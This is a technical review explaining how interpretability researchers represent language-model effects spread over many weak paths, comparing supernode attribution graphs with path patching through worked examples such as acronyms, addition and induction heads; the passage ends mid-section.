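# Ways of presenting a model's causal effects when they are spread over many weak paths

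## How an effect comes to be spread over many paths

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Mechanistic interpretability research explains these scores by the internal steps that produce them. The most readable explanation would be a chain, in which one part of the network detects a name, a second supplies the sport associated with it, and a third raises the score of "basketball". Researchers do find such chains, but the chains rarely account for the whole effect, because hundreds of smaller contributions usually run alongside them. A diagram of every contribution would be too large to read, so published accounts are shortened. The information lost depends on how the effect came to be spread out, which begins with the network's architecture.

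### Layers that add to a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of attention blocks and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention blocks copy information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, from which every later block takes its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs and the token's embedding, the list of numbers that first represents the token. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later block adds its negative. At the end, the model rescales the sum and applies a linear map to get the scores for the next token, called logits.

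A signal that layer 2 writes can go straight to the output. Layers 5 and 9 can also read it and add their own signals, and layer 9 can read what layer 5 added. Elhage and colleagues expressed this algebraically for small transformers without MLPs. Such a model is a product of matrices, layer by layer, and multiplying it out gives a sum in which each term is one complete path from input to output. With a single attention layer, the sum has one term for the direct path and one for each of the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel.

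The number of paths grows fast. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, work through a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times on the right, once for each path to the output: directly, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many studies in this field still use, has 24 blocks and therefore nearly 17 million paths, and more if one counts separate heads, neurons or moves between token positions.

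Most of those paths contribute almost nothing, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite earlier evidence that in networks of this type a small set of short paths often contributes most of the effect. Because f₁ is not linear, its response to f₀(x) + x is not the sum of its responses to f₀(x) and x, so the part of the output that belongs to each path has no definite value. Assigning a value to each path requires first making the network linear, at least around the one input under study.

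### Features, the replacement model and the attribution graph

The usual way of doing this comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a methods paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of the transcoder's units, called features, at zero on any given token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital", or promote one kind of output, such as a token that begins with D. In the cross-layer version, which the paper favours, a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

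Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.) This is too poor a match to explain the original, so the method adds a correction for each prompt. It puts the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as constants. It also holds fixed the original run's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each other position, and the denominators of its normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, though it may reach them by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation,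 which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. It has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight, the amount by which one unit of that activation changes the target's input. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.05 has an edge of 0.2. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its total input, before the threshold that decides whether the feature is active. The weight w is itself a sum, over every linear route from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Even a single arrow in the graph is a bundle of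 paths.

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the arithmetic exact, but it leaves the patterns themselves unexplained. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier token "Sally". The interesting part is why the model drew on that position, which depends on the attention pattern and which the graph does not explain. The method is still used with the same things held fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that handles both images and text.

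These graphs are very large. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 235 features are active per token on average, so a prompt of twenty tokens gives some 4,700 feature nodes and 11 million pairs of them. Many of those pairs cannot have an edge, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards in the text, but Ameisen and colleagues still report millions of edges for short prompts. Pruning, which removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output, reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. More recent work starts from similar sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features before any pruning, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) caps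 each graph at 100,000 feature nodes for prompts of 8 to 20 tokens.

Some of this spread comes from the transcoder and may not exist in the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features when they used transcoders trained separately for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the whole path into first-layer features. The source of the spread is less clear in an example from a joint 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words that end in "-nt", in "-en" and in "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The researchers could not decide whether the model really combines rough rules in this way or whether the transcoder had split one mechanism into several features.

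### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

A graph of the local replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change something inside the original model and observe the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the main technique with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers run the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its internal values. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite a chosen internal value with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is called patching, and the second prompt is called the counterfactual input. The choice of counterfactual input determines what the experiment can detect. Patching with the Louvre prompt identifies the parts of the model that deal with the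 landmark, while using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would identify the parts that deal with the language.

Ablation, a less precise method related to patching, removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many texts, or the value it takes on a counterfactual input. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to zero, because zero has no special meaning for most components, and prefer the counterfactual value to both.

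The result also depends on which run the values are put into. Putting counterfactual values into the original run shows which components are necessary to keep the behaviour, while putting original values into the counterfactual run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, neither is necessary and both are sufficient. Replacing the value of just one of them therefore has no effect in the original run but restores the behaviour in the counterfactual run.

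The output also needs a measure. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". It suits a transformer because the logits come from a sum, so a component adds roughly the same amount to the difference whatever the other components do. Probabilities are less suitable because a component's effect depends on the starting probability. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40. Counting right and wrong answers is worse still when many components contribute, because a component's effect is missed unless it changes whether the answer is right.

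*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tests models that take both pictures and text on cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promote the answer from training, and removing all of them together flips many predictions. On 85.5% of the flipped examples, removing any single head flips nothing, so a count of flips makes each head look dispensable. But removing one head still lowers the logit margin for the answer from training by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The paper treats the 85.5% as a measure of redundancy, but the margins fit better with many heads each contributing part of the effect, where losing any one is not enough to push the prediction past the threshold for a flip. The effect is less spread out in PaliGemma 3B, a smaller model, where one head accounts for 60.3% of the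 group's effect.

### Addition, duplication and backup

Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 2B activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut paths from Dallas straight to Austin. At least three different arrangements would produce a diagram with these two routes to one answer.

The routes may add up, each supplying part of the score. They may instead duplicate each other, so that each would be enough alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a stock example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Or one component may be a backup that contributes little or nothing until another component fails, which philosophers call preemption. In this variant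 of the rock example, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have hit only if hers had missed.

| Arrangement | Undisturbed run | Remove one component | Remove all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | All contribute | The output loses that component's part | The losses add up |
| Duplication | All are active | Little or no change | The effect disappears |
| Backup | The main component contributes, the backup hardly at all | Removing the main one brings in the backup, which makes up some or all of the loss | The effect disappears |

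The most common experiment is to remove components one at a time. This detects additive causes if the measure is sensitive enough, but it misses duplicates entirely. When a main component has a backup, the experiment detects the main component as long as the backup compensates for only part of its removal, but it misses the backup.

Mueller expected that most shared effects in neural networks would turn out to be additive, and knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous duplication in a large language model, though backups had already been documented. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for each arrangement in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They sorted the edges that arrive at a node into three kinds of gate: ADDER,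 where contributions sum; OR, where any one is enough; and AND, where all must be present. Then they removed one or two edges at a time, thirty times for each receiving node. Removing one edge at an OR gate hardly changed the output, while removing two at an ADDER gate did clearly more damage than removing one. The ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other kinds, which supports Mueller's expectation, but there were also OR gates, nearly all of which joined edges that served the same function. Chen and colleagues call these edges backup paths, a looser use of the word than Mueller's, since an edge that can replace another need not have been inactive beforehand.

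Addition and duplication can occur in different layers of the same model and produce the same ablation result. In the model that *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines, removing any single unit has almost no effect at any depth. In the first layer, this is because the network computes only a handful of distinct operations, with about 180 units for each, and four independent directions are enough to restore 95% of the layer's effect. The same reconstruction takes about 256 directions in layers 9 and 10, where 15 to 40 units jointly produce each operation and no single unit reproduces it. A near-zero score from ablating single units is therefore equally consistent with copying and with division of labour. Finding copies also doesn't show that they are redundant, because 180 copies could each add a small amount to the effect. Only removing them in groups would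 show how many the model can do without.

Researchers mostly present such an effect in one of four ways. Some group features with similar roles into a supernode and draw it as one box. Others name a set of paths, feed the counterfactual input to all the remaining paths, and measure how well the behaviour is preserved. Others score every edge by attribution and show only the strongest. Many papers give a single number, the share of the behaviour that the chosen part of the model reproduces or accounts for.

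## The case for grouping features into supernodes

Even after pruning, an attribution graph has too many nodes to read, and a single node often means little by itself. In the example Ameisen and colleagues use to introduce their method, their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The three features active on the word "Digital" respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, however, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group the three into a supernode and treat it as a single node.

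The argument for supernodes is that a single feature is often only part of a component of the mechanism, so a diagram should show the whole component. The weights in the acronym graph support this. One later feature promotes acronyms that contain DA, and the pruned graph has 35 edges into it, whose absolute weights add up to 1. The strongest edge comes from a "Digital" feature and has a weight of only 0.098. Two other "Digital" features add 0.045 and 0.017, for a total of 0.160. Four "Analytics" features have weights of 0.083, 0.065, 0.056 and 0.047, for a total of 0.251. A diagram of individual features would therefore make "Digital" look like the main source, even though the "Analytics" features together contribute over 50% more.

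Some of this fragmentation depends on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In a transcoder with 300,000 features, the broadest "during" feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest transcoder, with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. The number of nodes that stand for "say 'during'" therefore changes with the size of the transcoder, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" is less sensitive to that size.

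Repetition across layers also produces similar features. In many models, residual stream values grow exponentially from layer to layer, and the normalisation steps divide by their overall size, so older information becomes weak relative to new information. To keep information usable, the model has to write it again, more strongly, in many layers. Each rewriting can appear in the graph as another feature, as in the seven-step path of Copenhagen features. Researchers can group by hand any repeated features that a cross-layer transcoder leaves.

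### Choosing the members

Ameisen and colleagues choose how to group features based on the claim that a diagram has to support. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to the input or output tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. They generally also want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. If members affected a later node in opposite directions, a strong positive effect and a strong negative one could cancel out and appear as a single faint arrow.

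Actual groups don't always follow these preferences. The three "Group" features with edges into the DA feature described above have weights of +0.007, −0.005 and −0.011, so the supernode mixes positive and negative weights, although all three are tiny.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their edges, but no automatic method gave them all the groupings they needed. Birardi's *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* have since automated the grouping in different ways. Researchers who group features by hand can adjust the groups until the experiments come out well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues guarded against this when they applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by fixing their labels and groups before they measured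 the effect of any intervention.

### The edge between two groups

Arrows between boxes need weights too. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues compute

E(S→T) = Σ f(t) × A′(S→t) / Σ f(t)

where both sums run over the features t in T. A′(S→t) is the total weight of the edges from all members of S to t, after a scaling step that makes the absolute weights of all edges into t add up to 1. The factor f(t) is the external fraction of t, the share of its input that comes from outside T.

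Suppose that T has two features. One gets 0.9 of its input from outside the group and draws 0.5 from S. The other gets 0.3 from outside and draws 0.2 from S. The edge is then

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.51 / 1.2 = 0.425

A plain average of 0.5 and 0.2 would be 0.35. The formula gives more weight to the feature that brings information into the group than to the one that mostly relays information from its neighbour.

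The difference is small with two features but large in a long series of similar features. In a target group of five, for example, the first feature might get all its input from outside the group, including 0.8 from S, while each of the other four gets only 0.05 of its input from outside, including 0.04 from S. A plain average gives an edge of 0.19, which makes S look like a minor influence. The formula gives 0.67, which is closer to the truth because S supplies most of what enters the group and the other four features pass it on.

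The formula for an edge between two supernodes sums the weights over the source's members and averages them over the target's members. Many weak edges can therefore add up to one strong edge, but a target group does not appear to receive more just because it has more members.

### Changing a whole group at once

To test a supernode diagram, researchers multiply the activations of all members of a group by the same factor and write the resulting change into the outputs of the original model's MLPs. This intervention is called steering. They then record every other group's total activation, as a percentage of its normal value, and the next-token probabilities. A factor of 0 ablates the group. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use −1, which negates every activation. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of open models, now lets anyone steer a whole supernode.

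Suppressing a group of cross-layer features is difficult because each feature writes to many layers, and the members of the group write to different ones. If researchers added the change at each layer while the model ran, the change at layer 2 would alter the output of layer 3, and adding layer 3's own part would count the effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues first record the MLP outputs of an undisturbed run. In a second run, they fix the outputs up to a chosen end layer at the recorded values plus the change, and let the model compute the later layers. Attention patterns stay frozen throughout. For each group, they report the result for the end layer at which suppression affects the logit most, so the published effects are the largest that the procedure gives.

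Some confirmations from this procedure are weak evidence. Suppose in the diagram group A excites group B, and B excites group C. With attention frozen, suppressing A is nearly certain to lower B, because that direct effect follows from the same weights as the edge in the graph. The changes in C and in the output are the informative results. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give most weight to the output, which is easy to interpret and free of such artefacts.

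### An acronym from three words

The diagram for "DAG" has three main routes, one for each letter. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a box, which feeds a box that promotes the word's first letter in the right position. The letter boxes lead to a box for DA and a box for DAG, which raises the score of the output. The word boxes also have direct edges to the output, and a box for continuing an acronym contributes too. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting the attention patterns.

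Without intervention, the model gives "DAG" a probability of 99%. When the researchers steer the "Group" box at −1, "DAG" falls to 1% and "ADA" rises to 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. The top outputs are still acronyms containing DA. The intervention has removed the G and left the contributions of the other two words in place, as one would expect if the three routes are largely separate. Among the intermediate boxes, suppressing a word lowers the box for its own letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowers the box for DA.

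A further experiment tested the order of the steps. In the graph, "Analytics" acts on the output mostly through the boxes for A, DA and DAG, whose features are in layer 13 and beyond. An intervention that ends before layer 13 should therefore have its full effect, while one that continues further should have less, because fixing the MLP outputs of those layers keeps the later boxes from responding. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature at −10 with different end layers, and the interventions were most effective when they ended before the layers containing those boxes.

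### Two routes to basketball

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the same model gives "basketball" a probability of 65% and "football" 2%. The diagram for this prompt has two parallel routes. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through features for sport and for naming a sport, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from the name through a box of features for discussion of basketball, and raises "basketball" while lowering "football". Some boxes, including the one for Michael Jordan, also have direct edges to "basketball".

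The name's effect is spread over many features. One feature in the basketball box receives edges from eleven members of the "Michael Jordan and celebrities" box, with weights that range from 0.008 to 0.055 and sum to 0.303. Some of these members respond to "Jordan" as a last name, one responds to Michael Jordan and other famous Michaels, and several also respond to unrelated things. One is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features as long as they share the relevant aspect on this prompt.

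The same basketball feature gets about a quarter of its total input weight from other members of its own box, so its external fraction is about 0.75. Most of that quarter is a single edge of 0.201 from an earlier feature for the same topic, which is consistent with one signal passing through several layers.

Suppressing either the "sport" box or the "Michael Jordan" box at −1 strongly affects the score of "basketball" but has comparatively little effect on the other box. Suppressing the basketball box, halfway along the second route, also strongly affects the score. The small effects between the two starting boxes are good evidence that the routes run in parallel, because if one box fed the other, suppressing the first would have lowered the second.

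The large effects on the output don't rule out the possibility that the two routes are duplicates. Removing one of two duplicate routes should change little, but a factor of −1 removes the route's contribution and then subtracts it a second time. This could lower the score even if the other route were enough by itself. The stronger argument against duplication is that the routes do different things, because one raises sports in general and the other raises basketball above other sports.

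### Adding 36 and 59

The addition example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The smaller research model adds similarly but less precisely. In Haiku's diagram, the input features split each number into its last digit and its approximate size. Three routes follow: one computes the last digit of the sum, and the other two estimate its size at low and moderate precision. The routes combine near the end, where "about 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95.

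A layer of boxes that Ameisen and colleagues call lookup tables sits between the numbers and their sum. One box is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This step is necessary because a feature's input adds a part that depends only on the first number to a part that depends only on the second. Its input on 1+4 plus its input on 2+3 must therefore equal its input on 1+3 plus its input on 2+4. A feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 has to be active on 1+3 or 2+4 as well, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

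The interventions separate the last-digit route from the size routes. (The paper's text gives their strength as −1, but the figure label gives −2.) When the researchers suppress the "ends in 6" box, the last-digit route collapses, the size boxes stay mostly intact, and the model confidently answers 98, which ends in 8 as 9 plus 9 does. Suppressing "ends in 9" gives 91. By the same reasoning it should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. In both cases, the tens digit stays correct while the last digit is wrong.

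Suppressing the boxes for the approximate size of either number has the opposite effect. Activity falls in the low-precision lookup tables and the "about 92" box, while the last-digit route does not change. Suppressing boxes further along makes the answer less certain. When the researchers suppress the "6 and 9" lookup table, the probable answers span about five numbers. The range is wider when they suppress the box for sums ending in 95, perhaps because the "about 92" features alone then determine the answer.

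Of the three cases, addition gives the best support for the boxes themselves. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot exactly when each feature is active. When they used ordinary text, they had made mistakes such as labelling a "6 and 9" lookup feature as a feature for sums that end in 5. The features' roles also carry over to other sums. The "6 and 9" lookup table connects to features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, and the "ends in 5" box receives input from features for the other pairs of digits that add up to 5 or 15. A grouping that suited only one prompt would probably not fit such a regular pattern.

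### Why the interventions go below zero

Feature activations are either positive or zero, so multiplying a group's activations by −1 puts the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Researchers do this because setting a group to zero often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features play the roles the graph assigns them, but that an intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

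The acronym graph shows some of what an intervention can miss. The third-strongest edge into the DA feature (weight 0.071) comes from an error term, which no box contains. A feature for "digital" in compound nouns (weight 0.016) lies outside the "Digital" box. Suppose a signal has strength 10 and the members of a group carry 6 of it. Setting the group to zero leaves 4, which may be enough for the model to give the same answer. Multiplying the group by −1 instead removes 12 and leaves −2.

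Groups also differ in how strongly they must be steered to change the output. The box for the letter A contains one feature, while the box for D contains six. Steering the A box at −1 has only a minor effect on the output, partly because the box is small and partly because it acts through the DA box. Steering it at −5 has a noticeable effect. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which boxes affect which others, and in what direction, but poor evidence about how much of the answer a box normally accounts for.

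A swap is more convincing than suppression because it has to produce a particular new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They found a "Texas" box in the graph for this prompt, and a "California" box in the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" box and activated the "California" box in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Crudely disturbing the model might well have stopped it from saying "Austin", but would hardly have made it name the capital of the state they had put in. Such swaps can require activations well above a feature's usual range, and swapping in places that are not US states required the largest.

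### Several routes in one diagram

Grouping features makes a graph smaller. The diagram for "DAG" has nine boxes between the prompt and the output, while the graph for a similar acronym still has 55 nodes after the standard pruning. More importantly, grouping can reveal a source whose effect is spread over many weak edges. The "Michael Jordan" box, for example, has eleven edges into one basketball feature. A reader who saw only edges above 0.06 would see just one edge into that feature, an edge of 0.201 from another basketball feature, and would have no reason to think that the name mattered. Together, the name's features contribute 0.303, more than that edge.

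Grouping features also lets a reader see how several sources contribute to different parts of an answer. The addition diagram shows the route for the last digit beside the routes for the size, and shows where they meet. A list of the strongest features would include features from every route but would not show that some help determine the last digit and others the size. Researchers can also suppress each supernode, so the reader can compare the diagram with an experiment, as with the answer 98.

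These cases are a favourable selection. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published diagrams come from those successes. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups are coherent, and they deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour a finished diagram accounts for. The diagrams often omit parts that the model needs but that explain little, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem.

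## The case for testing sets of paths together

Supernode diagrams don't include a measure of how much they account for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make such a measure central to their method. They think a claim about where a network produces a behaviour should name a set of paths, and a single experiment should test the whole set. The claim is that the named paths carry all the information that affects the output on a stated collection of inputs. If so, changing the input to every other path will not change the output.

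Testing paths together suits an effect spread over many weak paths, because leaving a hundred of them out of the named set produces a visible error even if removing any one would change the output too little to notice.

A set of paths can also express claims that a list of components can't. Suppose layer 3 matters because it adds directly to the output, and layer 7 matters but doesn't use layer 3's signal. A list of important components would contain both layers whether or not layer 3 feeds layer 7.

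Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to measure how one attention head in GPT-2 small affects later heads and the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method in 2023 to any number of paths, in any network that can be drawn as a graph without loops.

### A separate input for every path

The two-layer network described earlier computes G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. Suppose both layers matter but f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output. (This can happen in a transformer when f₁ is an attention layer that reads directions of the residual stream that f₀ doesn't write to.) Then the path from x through f₀ and then f₁ is unimportant, and the other three are important.

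Ordinary patching cannot test this claim. Replacing the output of f₀ would change what f₁ receives, but it would also change f₀'s direct contribution to the final sum. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore rewrite the graph first. Wherever two later steps use the same intermediate result, they copy everything that leads up to it, so that each step has its own copy. They repeat this until no two steps share anything. The graph is then a tree, and they call the operation Treeify. Each path now starts from its own copy of the input:

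G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are the same text, the tree gives exactly the original network's output. To test the hypothesis, the researchers put the original input in x₀, x₁ and x₂, put a counterfactual input in x₃, and compare the tree's output with the original output.

In a toy case, the inputs are single numbers, f₀ doubles its input, and f₁ subtracts 4 from its input and returns zero if the result is negative. The original input 3 gives an output of 14, and the counterfactual input 1 gives 3. Setting x₃ to 1 and every other input to 3 gives f₁(2 + 3) + 6 + 3 = 10. This differs from the original output by 4, so the hypothesis is wrong and f₁ does use f₀'s output.

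The same example shows why the paths need a joint test. Putting the counterfactual input only in x₂, the direct route into f₁, moves the output by 2. Changing x₂ and x₃ together moves it by 5, rather than the 6 one might expect, because f₁ reaches its floor of zero. Only an experiment on the pair reveals this shortfall.

When a hypothesis leaves out several paths, they all receive the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered drawing a different input for each path but decided against it. Suppose three parts of a network compute the same function and a later step averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual input, the average is a value the network could produce, whereas three different inputs give a blend that may never occur in normal operation and can disturb every later step. A shared input also lets two paths that cancel each other count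 as unimportant together, even if each matters alone. It also saves computation, because the software can calculate f₀ of the counterfactual input once and reuse it.

### How much a set of paths explains

In a large network, hardly any small set of paths reproduces the output exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the size of the error. Let x_r be an original input, x_c a counterfactual one, and G_H(x_r, x_c) the output of the tree with x_r on the named paths and x_c on all the others. Let δ be a measure of the distance between two outputs. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives

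average unexplained effect (AUE) = mean of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

average total effect (ATE) = mean of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

The average total effect is the error from treating no path as important, so an empty set of paths scores 0%. The set of all paths scores 100%, and a set that does worse than the empty one scores below 0%. In the toy case, the unexplained effect is 4 and the total effect is 11, so the three named paths explain 64%.

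An average can hide large errors on a few inputs, for which the network may use a different mechanism. Where rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest error instead. A large denominator can also inflate the score. The distance δ is often a difference in loss, the training penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. If a model is usually right and confident, the wrong input produces an enormous loss, and even a poor hypothesis then scores close to 100%. Other researchers use ratios with different baselines.

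A high score means that the named paths are enough, but others might be enough too. For example, in a majority vote among identical components, any majority scores 100%. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that for about a third of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, joining the early steps of one working path to the late steps of another made a new path that also restored the answer.

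### Path-specific effects

The underlying idea comes from causal inference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Varying the drug while holding aspirin intake fixed reveals the drug's direct effect. The indirect effect through aspirin is harder to isolate, because holding variables fixed never shuts off the drug's direct action. Pearl solved this by deactivating paths instead of fixing variables.

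In Pearl's worked example, X affects Z, both affect W, and Z and W both affect Y. Holding Z or W constant would block the path X → Z → W → Y, so Pearl isolates it by choosing which values each equation receives. The equation for W gets the new value of Z but the old value of X, and the equation for Y gets the new value of W but the old value of Z. The resulting change in Y is the path-specific effect.

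Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues perform the same operation, but they name the paths that do not carry the change rather than, as Pearl does, the paths that do. Their hypothesis therefore amounts to the claim that the path-specific effect of all the paths they do not name, taken together, is zero.

Such effects are often impossible to estimate in patients. One would need to know how much aspirin an untreated person would have taken if treated, and nobody can observe the same person in both conditions. Researchers can measure these effects in a neural network by running the same model on both inputs and combining values from the two runs.

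### Fifteen paths for induction

The main case study of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is induction, in which a model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high confidence. Elhage and colleagues had explained induction with two attention heads. At the position of "athan", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "N". When "N" occurs again, an induction head uses that record to attend to "athan" and copy it into the prediction.

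An attention head has three kinds of input. The query determines what the head looks for, the keys determine which positions match, and the values are what it copies. In the simple explanation, the query depends only on the current token, the value only on the token to be copied, and the key only on the output of the previous-token head.

The researchers tested this on a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs, using the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts. They inspected attention patterns and identified head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. A score of 0% means that a hypothesis does as badly as one in which no path through the two induction heads matters. In their example, a song lyric, the simple explanation consists of 15 paths: one into the query, one into the value and 13 into the key, with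 one key path for each token the previous-token head could draw from.

| Hypothesis | Paths it includes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The 15 paths of the simple explanation | 28.2% |
| Positional | Also routes from the same tokens through all first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Also routes from slightly earlier tokens into queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Final | Also routes by which head 1.5 can recognise the token it copies | 73.5% |

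The initial score of 28.2% is much lower than separate tests would suggest. The claim about the value explains 64.1% by itself, the claim about the query 48.7% and the claim about the key 53.3%. Each of those tests left the other two inputs undisturbed, whereas testing all three claims together let the errors accumulate.

Testing the positional hypothesis showed that the induction heads receive a token's identity by several routes. Some first-layer heads attend largely to their own position, so their output is little more than a transformed copy of the token there. The simple explanation included only the direct routes for the value and the query. Adding the eight routes through first-layer heads raised the separate score for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%.

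The score for the key rose only slightly, to 55.8%. The researchers had also dropped every token before the one that precedes the copied token, and some of those earlier tokens probably mattered. Head 0.6, for instance, attends to several recent tokens. This suggested that the model matches longer sequences, recognising A1 A2 when it has seen A1 A2 B before. A three-token window was the shortest that worked well, and including it gave the long hypothesis.

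Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for what was still missing by marking the tokens in individual texts where the patched model's loss differed from the original's. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the loss tended to be higher on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had appeared before. The researchers propose that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means attending to tokens that are likely to recur, whatever came before them. As they expected, the long hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on repeats of less common tokens. Adding paths that let head 1.5 detect the repeated token directly brought the overall score to 73.5%. The researchers suspect that the induction heads have other functions too.

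The study is a good argument for testing the whole set of paths. The attention patterns fitted the simple explanation, and the two kinds of head do have the roles it describes. Only the score of 28.2% showed how much of the heads' behaviour the explanation left out.

### Two heads out of 144

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number and favours round ones. Only attention can move information about N to the position of the hyphen, so the researchers asked which of the model's 144 heads do this.

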